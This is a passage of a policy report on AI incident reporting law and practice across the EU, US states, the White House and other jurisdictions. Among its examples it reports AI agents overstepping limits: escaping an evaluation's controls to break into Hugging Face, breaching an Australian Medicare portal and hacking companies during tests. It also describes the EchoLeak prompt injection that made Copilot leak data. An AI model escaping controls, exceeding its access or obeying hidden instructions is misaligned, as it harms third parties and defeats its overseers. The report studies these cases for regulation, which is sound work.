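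The victim also differs. Pustozerova and colleagues describe the usual assumption in security reporting, that an attacker exploits a weakness and harms the system's operator. This simplifies a little, because a data breach also harms the people whose data it exposes, and the operator may have been careless. Still, the operator can usually blame a criminal. Nobody attacked the triage chatbot, the harmed party is a patient, and the organisations that would have to report are the ones that built the chatbot or chose to rely on it.

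CISA's new reporting form, introduced in November 2026, reflects the assumption that an incident has an attacker. According to Mascellino, it includes questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. None of these would apply to a hospital with a faulty triage chatbot. Hugging Face could tick "hacking techniques", but the form's standard vocabulary for describing observed activity is MITRE ATT&CK, a framework for adversary behavior. An agent that broke in during a test, with no adversary behind it, would fit the technical questions much better than any question about motive.

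When an AI agent breaks into a system, breach law also places the duty to report on the organisation that may know least about the incident. Under the GDPR, the organisation responsible for the personal data must notify the regulator, but the time limit starts only when it becomes aware of the breach. Anthropic found a January 2026 incident in August by searching its own transcripts. If the target of such an incident hadn't noticed it, the time limit would start only when the AI company told them. Separately requiring the AI company to tell the target promptly would close that gap.

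### Cause, remedy and end date

Someone investigating a breach looks for the route the attacker took, such as a stolen password or an unpatched server. Logs may be missing and the attacker may never be identifiable, but once the route is known, another engineer can usually test whether it works. An AI incident can be harder to reproduce, because a chatbot may give a different answer when engineers replay the same conversation. Pustozerova and colleagues note that in systems of several agents, every component may perform as expected and the fault may arise only from how the components interact. Testing the components one at a time would not reveal such a fault.

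A report of harm also has to show that the AI system caused it. For the triage system, the report would have to establish that the ranking was wrong, that staff relied on it, and that faster treatment would have reduced the harm to the patient. Only a doctor can judge the last point, and even a doctor may be unsure. An organization can send a breach notice without showing that the breach harmed anyone, because the notice reports the compromise itself.

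Security teams can often close an attacker's route with a patch, and Pustozerova and colleagues observe that patching typically makes a system less vulnerable in future. For agents, they cite researchers who would treat the AI model as an untrusted component and enforce security in the system around it. The same approach for the triage chatbot would be to send every patient with chest pain to a nurse, but the chatbot would then save less time than intended.

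A breach has a fairly natural end, the day the attacker loses access, although the stolen data may circulate for years. Deciding whether an AI fault has ended is often a statistical judgement. If a fault appeared once in 100,000 conversations before a correction, the provider needs about 300,000 conversations without a recurrence to be 95 per cent confident that the rate has fallen. A chatbot with a million conversations a day would reach that number in about seven hours. A hospital using AI to triage 200 patients a day would need around four years. Both figures assume that someone would notice every recurrence. An accurate report might therefore give the date of the correction and the number of conversations and recurrences since then, and leave the end date open.

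### Who else has the same problem?

An AI fault is harder to trace across deployments than a software flaw. A flaw in widely used software exposes every organisation that runs it, but each can check its version number and install the update. By contrast, hundreds of hospitals may use the same triage model with different prompts, patients and staff, so a fault may be dangerous in some and invisible in others. Another company's model could also have the same weakness because its developers trained it on similar data, and checking version numbers would not reveal that. Pustozerova and colleagues list whether incidents and vulnerabilities generalise from one agent to another as an open research question.

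This affects who must be told about an incident. Under the GDPR, an organisation notifies its data protection authority, and the people affected if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. NIS2 reports go to a national authority or a computer security response team, and CIRCIA reports will go to CISA. Under AI-specific laws, reports go to other authorities. For the triage fault, the most urgent recipients would be the other hospitals, which a breach law is unlikely to cover if their own systems are intact.

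Patients would also need a different kind of notice. After a data breach, people can change their passwords or watch their bank accounts, but a woman the chatbot sent home in April needs a doctor to check her heart. To find her, the hospital has to search old conversations for patients like her, so it must have kept the logs and be able to link them to names. Privacy rules may lead it to delete or separate those records. Pustozerova and colleagues acknowledge this tension between detailed logging and the principle that organisations should hold no more personal data than they need.

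### Reporting flaws before they do harm

Much of breach reporting carries over to AI incidents. NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice later, which would suit an AI incident whose cause is still unknown. CISA wants more detailed reports so that it can connect events that would otherwise look unrelated, and an AI authority would likewise need to spot a single fault behind complaints from several hospitals. NIST, NSA and CISA base their voluntary practices for AI agents on existing cybersecurity guidance, and NIST plans to update its general guide to incident response.

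The most useful practice to borrow may be coordinated disclosure, which deals with flaws before anyone exploits them. A researcher who finds a security flaw tells the maker privately, gives it time to prepare a fix, and then publishes the details so that users know to update. A public register, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives the flaw an identifier so that everyone can refer to the same problem.

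Some AI flaws are already catalogued as cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Pustozerova and colleagues list several in AI agents that have CVE numbers, including EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant Copilot. In 2025 researchers showed that a single email with hidden instructions could make Copilot leak internal data. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the researchers published their findings and said that it had affected no customers. An incident database that only recorded cases of harm would have no entry for EchoLeak, although other makers of AI assistants could learn a great deal from it.

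Cybersecurity reporting works less well for flaws that can cause harm without an attacker. Suppose an outside researcher discovers that the triage chatbot underrates chest pain in older women. The provider should hear about this before anyone gets hurt, but CVE catalogues weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, and this flaw can injure patients without an attacker. Pustozerova and colleagues mention two proposals that go some way towards a register for AI, though both lean towards security. One is Cattell and Ghosh's 2024 design for CVE-like reports, and the other is a minimal set of fields for AI vulnerabilities that Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli published in 2026.

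The period of secrecy is also harder to justify. Security researchers keep a flaw quiet because publication would help attackers before users can protect themselves. Publicising the triage fault wouldn't help an attacker, and delay puts more patients at risk, so the provider should warn hospitals at once, even without a fix. Secrecy makes more sense for a method of getting past a model's safety training, which a malicious user could copy the same day. The people running an AI disclosure programme would need to ask finders whether publicity would help someone cause harm, and set the waiting period accordingly.

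### Should governments start with security?

McGregor advises governments to collect reports of AI security incidents first and add other AI incidents once they have the capacity. McGregor argues that governments have decades of experience with CVE and responsible disclosure, and that AI-enabled attacks are becoming more sophisticated. The argument is also political, since people broadly accept that sharing security data serves both companies and the public, whereas a government record of harm could help people sue powerful companies. McGregor notes that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission had to fight for its authority to collect and publish data on product hazards, and that this authority remains contested.

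McGregor also wants governments to label such a collection as AI security-incident data, so that nobody mistakes it for a record of all AI harm. The security and general safety communities need different information, and McGregor warns that imposing one community's norms on the other slows adoption. H.R. 9333, a bill in the US Congress, would define the full range of terms, from vulnerabilities to adverse events, and begin with voluntary measures. McGregor sees it as a way to extend security practices to AI while leaving room for other safety data later.

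This order leaves out many of the people whom AI harms. McGregor's examples of AI incidents include a camera that mistook the text on a pedestrian's shirt for a licence plate, a companion chatbot that allegedly influenced a teenager towards suicide, and fraudsters who used face-swapping to get past a bank's identity checks. A security collection would exclude the camera and the chatbot. It might also exclude the fraud, because Raunak and Cihon's category for AI cybersecurity incidents covers only attacks on AI systems, and the fraudsters used AI as a tool.

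Nobody has good figures for how much harm a security-only collection would miss. Pustozerova and colleagues found relatively few documented attacks on AI systems in real use, partly because criminals still prefer cheaper methods such as phishing and stolen passwords. They also found that security incidents make up a significant fraction of recorded incidents with language models and agents. A security-only collection might therefore cover incidents with agents reasonably well but do a poor job of covering those with chatbots that advise people or systems that make decisions about them.

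McGregor intends the omission to be temporary, but CIRCIA's history suggests that the first stage could take years. Congress passed the law in 2022. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline and was still waiting for approval in November 2026, after many commenters had asked for a narrower scope and a lighter burden. If security reporting is the politically easy part, a second stage for harm to patients and teenagers could be many years away. Voluntary collection would be quicker because it doesn't need a rule, and a government could accept voluntary reports of harm from the start, under a separate label, while it builds the security system. NIST's May 2026 plans were closer to this approach, with one workstream on attacks and another on misuse and malfunction. However, Raunak and Cihon focused the second workstream particularly on national security and public safety,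 so a single patient whose heart attack was missed might not qualify.

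## Which AI incidents must be reported today, and to whom?

As of December 2026, the law requires reports of only a narrow set of AI incidents. The EU AI Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. California requires reports from frontier developers, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. US federal law imposes no general duty to report, although the White House demanded reports in October. Older laws on medical devices and vehicles cover some AI failures because they apply to the product whether or not it contains AI.

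| Regime | Who reports | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident | Market surveillance authority of the country where it happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No public notice required |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | No public notice required |
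| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services; a body such as the police if life is at risk | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident, defined much as in California | New AI office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Yearly report from that office |

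### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if it serves one of a list of sensitive uses. The list includes emergency patient triage, so the hospital chatbot would qualify. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

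- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The 15-day limit starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If the second hospital in the triage case worked out what had happened and then took 12 days to tell the provider, the provider might have only three days left to report. After a death, a suspected link is enough to require a report.

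It is less clear whether Article 73 applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of its high-risk rules through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, these dates concern Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so formally its original date of 2 August 2026 still stands.

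However, Section 1 of Chapter III contains the rules that make a system high-risk. Until those rules apply, Article 73 arguably covers no systems. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, counts incident reporting among the high-risk duties that the EU postponed. Most plausibly, the triage provider does not have to report under Article 73 before December 2027, though a cautious provider might report a death anyway.

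Article 26 requires a deployer such as the hospital to tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities, when it identifies a serious incident. This duty has clearly been postponed until December 2027 as well, because Article 26 belongs to Section 3. Orrick notes that the new requirements will apply to listed systems already on the market by that date only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, but that systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

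Article 73 also required the European Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission was still consulting on a draft that November and does not appear to have published a final version since. The delay matters because, as DLA Piper points out, the Act leaves many terms in its definition of a serious incident vague or undefined. Some providers would not know where to send a report, because only nine of the 27 member states had fully named their AI Act authorities by June 2026, according to the news site Forkast. The Omnibus eases this problem for some companies by making the AI Office the recipient of reports about systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, and about AI inside very large online platforms and search engines.

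### Medical devices and automated vehicles

Medical-device law already covers some incidents that Article 73 will cover only later. If an AI system is itself a medical device, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and deaths and injuries are reported under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. That regulation defines a serious incident more broadly than the AI Act does, because it includes events that might have led to a death or a serious decline in someone's health. If the triage chatbot counts as a medical device, as software that informs treatment often does, its manufacturer would probably have to report the March near miss under the device rules, even though the AI Act would not require it.

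The US Food and Drug Administration similarly requires device manufacturers to report a malfunction within 30 days if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. Hospitals have ten working days to report a death that a device may have caused. The agency publishes many device reports in a searchable database.

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has required crash reports for automated vehicles since 2021. Under the June 2025 version of its order, companies must report the most serious crashes within five days and lesser ones monthly, and NHTSA publishes the data. A company must report a crash if the automated system was on shortly beforehand, without first deciding whether the software was to blame. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, that decision could delay a report for weeks.

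### General-purpose models in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. Their providers must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers. The Act sets no deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice does. The Commission accepts the code as a way to show compliance with the Act.

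act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the code's time limits. Providers have two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They then send an update every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The Act never mentions near misses, but *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) found them mentioned in three of the code's measures. For example, a provider must reassess its safety framework if near misses suggest that its risks have become unacceptable. The provider doesn't have to report each near miss to the AI Office. According to act legal, a report can include data on near misses if they seem connected to a serious incident, so the Office may learn of them only after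 the harm has occurred.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide turnover.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 sets a higher threshold for reporting. Of its four kinds of critical safety incident, two require a death or injury and one requires harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

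The law requires a developer to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it, according to the reporting section reproduced by Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains that members of the public can report through the same confidential portal. The Office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

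The public will learn little about individual cases, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the Office publishes only an anonymised yearly summary that leaves out trade secrets and sensitive security details. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It could be almost empty if nothing that has happened so far meets the definition.

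SB 53 also lets the Office accept a federal law or guidance document in place of its own reporting rules if the federal standard is at least as strict. A developer that chose this route would break California law if it then failed to follow the federal document, so voluntary federal guidance could become binding on some companies.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that both laws cut the reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition of a reportable incident as California. The shorter deadline doesn't apply to events outside that definition.

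### What the White House has demanded

No federal statute fills the gap. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that some AI incidents fall under general laws that weren't written for AI. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states require notice when certain kinds of personal data leak. But a company whose model behaves alarmingly in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if no data leaks, investors lose no money and no consumer is injured.

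The administration at first relied on cooperation, announcing an executive order and an accord with leading AI companies on 29 September 2026. Robles (2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*) reports that the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them. But on 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip, the leaders of the White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm. Gold (2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*) calls the declaration a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

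*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement, which describes the process as "not optional". The statement doesn't define an incident, cite a statute, set a deadline in days or specify a penalty. The only agreement it mentions is a memorandum of understanding with the frontier companies. A court would therefore have little to enforce, though a company that depends on the government's goodwill may well comply.

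The task force first met officially on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that its members did not discuss new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, took on building a system for AI companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software vendor's site, describes a recommendation that agencies limit, for at least 12 months, the liability of companies that report voluntarily. If that account is right, the government had changed its approach again by November and now treats as voluntary the reporting it called mandatory five weeks earlier.

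### The Hugging Face break-in under each law

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation bypassed the company's controls, reached the open internet and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. METR, an independent evaluation group, later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly and notified the EU, while California officials said it fell below the state's threshold. The table applies each part of the two legal definitions to the event.

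| Legal test | Does the break-in meet it? |
|---|---|
| California: theft or alteration of a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised access to them, that results in death or injury | No, because nobody died or suffered an injury |
| California: harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident | No. A cyberattack without human supervision is one of the kinds of conduct covered, but nobody has reported damage on that scale |
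| California: loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | No. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but without injury |
| California: a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and so demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |
| EU: death or serious harm to health | No |
| EU: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Probably not. A platform for sharing AI models is hard to class as critical infrastructure, and the disruption would have to be irreversible |
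| EU: breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | Only if, for example, the agents exposed personal data unlawfully |
| EU: serious harm to property or the environment | Doubtful. It depends on whether compromised servers and data count as property, and on how bad the damage was |

California's fourth test comes closest to being met. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, and a lawyer could argue that the evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI itself. But getting past a control is not necessarily deception, and the state would also have to show that the behavior demonstrated a higher risk of catastrophe. METR found that the agents mainly seemed to want to know how the evaluation was scored, which suggests that they had no wider destructive aim, but also that hundreds of agents will attack a real company for a trivial reason. The officials' conclusion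 is defensible on the law's wording, but it means that a law written for frontier AI did not require a report of one of the most serious known cases of agents escaping control.

An incident too minor to require a report can still lead to a lawsuit. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the same break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

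In the EU, the four statutory outcomes alone would make a weak case for a duty to report the break-in, and Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably does not cover it. The argument for a duty rests instead on the Commission's guidelines, which state that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, and on the code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025 and which gives such breaches a five-day deadline. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026), written for the legal site Lawfare, concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

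A similar event could go unreported. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the code does not bind companies that have not signed it. An agent could also do something alarming that would not qualify as a cybersecurity breach, such as filing visa applications on a public website.

Incidents involving unreleased models may fall outside the Act. Zhang Ying, in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), argues that the Act's duties depend on a provider placing a model on the EU market, and that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Many of the summer's incidents happened during internal tests of this kind. However, act legal reads the code's reporting commitments as covering a model's whole life, including before deployment. That helps if the provider has signed the code, but a voluntary code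 cannot extend the Act's reach. SB 53 handles internal testing better, since its incident reports expressly cover whether an incident involved internal use of a frontier model.

OpenAI's other incidents show how uncertain the EU threshold is. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that the company had filed a serious incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over. Hennis notes that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and no published account pointed to a breach of fundamental-rights law. Yet Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. OpenAI may have had good reasons for treating the cases differently, but they are not obvious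 from the wording of the Act.

After OpenAI filed a report on Hugging Face, the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the lab incidents as the first test of the EU's enforcement. The Office can also request information without waiting for a report. Stegmüller's *Hugging-Face-Hack* describes its demand that OpenAI and Anthropic provide details about incidents in their cybersecurity tests. This power is useful only once the Office knows what to ask about, and both companies had already disclosed incidents of their own.

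Neither regime deals well with a series of small events. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the gaps that Gomez and colleagues (2026) found when they compared SB 53 with the AI Act. Neither law requires near misses to be reported or provides a way to add together related incidents that each fall below the threshold. Twenty visa applications, or break-ins at five companies, would therefore each be tested against the threshold separately.

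### The rest of the world

China has had a reporting rule for longer, but it is triggered by illegal content. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require providers that discover such content to deal with it and report it to the authorities. A provider could therefore have to report a banned image that hurt nobody, but the rule may not cover a chatbot's bad medical advice.

Outside the United States and China, Schwab and colleagues examined general-purpose AI rules in 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Sixteen have provisions in at least three of four areas, one of which is serious incident reporting, but only 22 per cent of all the provisions are in binding law. Reporting duties mostly come from older regimes and fall on organisations those regimes already supervised, such as platforms and regulated firms. A bank might have to tell its financial regulator that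 an AI system had failed, while the company that built the model would not have to tell anyone. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) similarly found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries they assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach, then sent an email to a general public inbox. Most of the three-month delay came before OpenAI knew of the breach, so a reporting deadline would have shortened only the last month. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of finishing its internal investigation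 first. Google similarly took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

Australia's data-breach law would not have solved the problem because, like the GDPR, it puts the duty to report on the organisation that holds the data, which here was the government. The law may not have applied if the portal held only statistics. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning tougher rules for AI companies (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, 2026).

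If Australia copied California's definition, OpenAI would probably not have had to report the Medicare breach, since nobody was injured and the damage was small. A rule for such cases would have to cover unauthorised access by an AI agent even without proven harm, require the developer to tell the owner of the affected system, and give companies a staffed address for reports.

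## How can a reporting system get people to report?

Reporting an AI incident usually creates work and risk for the reporter and mainly helps other people. In the triage case, the first hospital would have had to use staff time to report the March near miss and admit that it had relied on a faulty chatbot, but the patient who needed the warning was at another hospital. The provider had even more to lose, because a report would have alerted customers, regulators and lawyers to a fault that had not yet hurt anyone.

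Hoefer observes that incident reports become more sensitive as they become more useful. A candid report describes what failed, when the company discovered it, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Those details could help another developer prevent the same failure, but could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor show that the company was at fault. Telling the affected party can also bring criticism. After Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip, the police complained that the company had taken about two months to detect and report it.

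AI companies face legal risk over safety incidents. In August 2026, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). In October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency wants documents on safety incidents, among other things. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and making deceptive claims about safety, according to Scripps News' *California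 AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

None of this shows that disclosure caused the legal actions. The FTC's inquiry began in the summer, before Anthropic's October disclosures, and the victim of the Hugging Face break-in could have revealed it. But a company's lawyers will notice that a frank internal report is the kind of document the FTC requested. Wei and Heim warn that firms afraid of litigation may deliberately keep fewer records, in which case a reporting rule could leave investigators with less evidence than before.

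### What a duty achieves by itself

A law requiring people to report may achieve little by itself, as medicine shows. Doctors have a professional duty to report suspected adverse drug reactions, and in some countries a legal one. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had looked intensively for reactions and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94 per cent of the reactions had not been reported.

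Doctors reported serious reactions only slightly more often. In studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, a median of 85 per cent still went unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. The national monitoring programme received reports of about 4 per cent of the 674 cases over six years, or roughly 27. Higher rates are possible, since one Australian centre had filed reports for 71.6 per cent of 81 patients with severe skin reactions.

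The pooled figures mix countries with and without a legal duty, so they cannot isolate the effect of a law. But they suggest that fear of lawsuits is only part of the problem, because a doctor who reports a side effect is usually reporting somebody else's product. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated an earlier review, which had found that under-reporting was strongly related to professionals' knowledge and attitudes. A nurse who uses a triage chatbot is in much the same position as these doctors. Legal protection would not help if the nurse did not know that a wrong ranking was reportable, or thought nobody would read the form.

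A mandate probably works better on companies, which have staff whose job is to comply. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that medical device manufacturers, which are required to report, submit 90 per cent of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database. The estimate doesn't show how many events manufacturers leave out, and they can pass on only what hospitals tell them.

Companies also exploit loose wording. Some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification, and Wei and Heim describe research showing that companies then didn't report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. When federal requirements on safety defects were unclear, carmakers denied that the defects existed or were related to safety. One later recalled its cars for the same faults the regulator had identified.

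### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim studied nine US industries, including nuclear power, aviation and health care, and divided the design of a reporting system into seven dimensions. Their paper appeared in the proceedings of AAAI 2026, a major AI research conference. For each dimension, the table adds the main way the choice affects people's willingness to report.

| Dimension | Options | Effect on willingness to report |
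|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning, or accountability for harm | Candour is safer in a system that exists only for learning |
| Who reports and who receives | Users, victims, employees, companies and others; regulators or neutral bodies | People hesitate to confess to a body that can punish them |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Separate channels can leave people unsure where a case belongs |
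| Level of risk | Hazards, situations that expose people to them, near misses, harm | An event without harm carries less legal risk, but staff may see no point in reporting it |
| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | A penalty for silence works only if somebody can detect the silence |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Hiding names reduces the fear of reprisal |
| What follows a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | People lose interest if nothing changes and hold back if they expect a fine |

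A reporting system's policy goal largely determines the other choices. Wei and Heim found few systems that pursue both learning and accountability, because learning depends on candid reports, and people are less candid when they may face the consequences that accountability requires. If a voluntary system sends reports straight to an agency that issues fines, few of the people responsible for an incident will use it. A government that wants both learning and accountability may need two systems.

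### Mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for CSET, distinguishes three kinds of reporting. In mandatory reporting, the law requires organisations to report certain incidents. In voluntary reporting, an agency or professional body invites reports under clear guidelines. Citizen reporting is similar to voluntary reporting, but the reports come from the public, journalists and watchdog groups.

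Mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting all have gaps. Mandatory reporting misses any incident outside the legal definition. US health care has relied on voluntary reporting, which missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. Citizen databases depend on volunteers and press coverage, so they contain little about events that never made the news. Dixon and Frase therefore want all three, with a central authority setting minimum requirements that each agency can adapt. For the triage chatbot, the provider would have to report the May injury, the first hospital could volunteer the March near miss, and a patient's daughter could report a case that neither organisation had noticed.

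Overlapping channels are useful because different people see different things. Wei and Heim describe the US Federal Aviation Administration's records of aircraft striking birds and other wildlife. One central system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of all reports and added details to another 7 per cent that also came from elsewhere.

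Too many channels can make reporting harder. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate one another. One solution is a single contact point, such as the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which forwards each report to the right agency. But few consumers report problems to the government. In a European Commission poll of people who had experienced problems with products, 81 per cent had told the retailer or service provider, 26 per cent the manufacturer and only 10 per cent a public authority. An AI reporting system would therefore miss most complaints from users unless deployers and providers collected them and passed them on.

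This is especially true of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing what happens. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) criticise New York's RAISE Act for regulating models according to the resources used to train them. They want reporting to cover the whole supply chain and risk criteria to be based on how autonomous a system is, where people use it and what tools it has. They also argue that the Act gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting, and suggest making reports less burdensome to file and requiring reporters to document conflicts of interest.

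### Near misses

Legal duties to report usually begin at serious harm, and near-miss systems tend to be voluntary. The main argument for including near misses is that they are common. Wei and Heim cite a medical estimate that near misses may occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. Near misses are also easier to discuss openly because there is no injury to sue over. Wei and Heim report a consensus in safety research that organisations should not punish people for reporting their own near misses.

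The main argument against requiring companies to report near misses is that, in practice, they are hard to identify consistently. A death is hard to overlook, but someone has to decide whether an event was nearly harmful, and two companies may decide differently. A company that applied a vague rule conscientiously would file far more reports than a careless competitor and so look more dangerous. A mandatory rule therefore needs a trigger that engineers can recognise, such as an agent reaching a system outside its test environment, while a voluntary channel can accept reports of anything that seemed alarming.

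### Names and recipients

Wei and Heim distinguish between open systems, which reveal who filed a report, confidential systems, where only the recipient knows, and anonymous systems, where nobody knows. Fear of reprisal is a leading reason individuals do not report, and some of that fear persists even in anonymous systems. Anonymity also prevents investigators from asking the reporter follow-up questions, such as which version of the chatbot was running, and makes false reports harder to filter out. Confidentiality is usually the better compromise for employees. When companies are required to report, most systems record their names, which is necessary if the goal is to hold them responsible.

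A regulator can order a recall or impose a fine, so it is a natural recipient of mandatory reports and complaints from the public. Wei and Heim note that a regulator may also have a reason not to search thoroughly for incidents, since a long list of them could make it look ineffective. A neutral body earns more trust from people who fear punishment, but it has to persuade companies to cooperate. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, has no regulatory powers. It lets outside parties take part in its investigations, which they have a reason to do because it gives them access to information about the accident.

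California has done little to separate collecting reports from enforcing the law. Developers send reports to the Office of Emergency Services, but the attorney general enforces SB 53 and has also sued OpenAI. A company deciding whether to volunteer a borderline case might reasonably wonder who else would see the report.

### How the US aviation system works

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is the usual model for voluntary reporting. AOPA's *NASA ASRS reports*, a guide from a pilots' association, traces it to a 1974 airline crash, after which investigators found that people in aviation were not sharing what they knew. The FAA, which regulates US aviation, decided that people would say more to another organization, so NASA runs the system.

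Suppose a pilot misunderstands an instruction and climbs above the altitude that air traffic control had assigned. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the process:

1. The pilot sends NASA a form describing what happened, on paper or online. An identification strip on the form holds the pilot's name and contact details.
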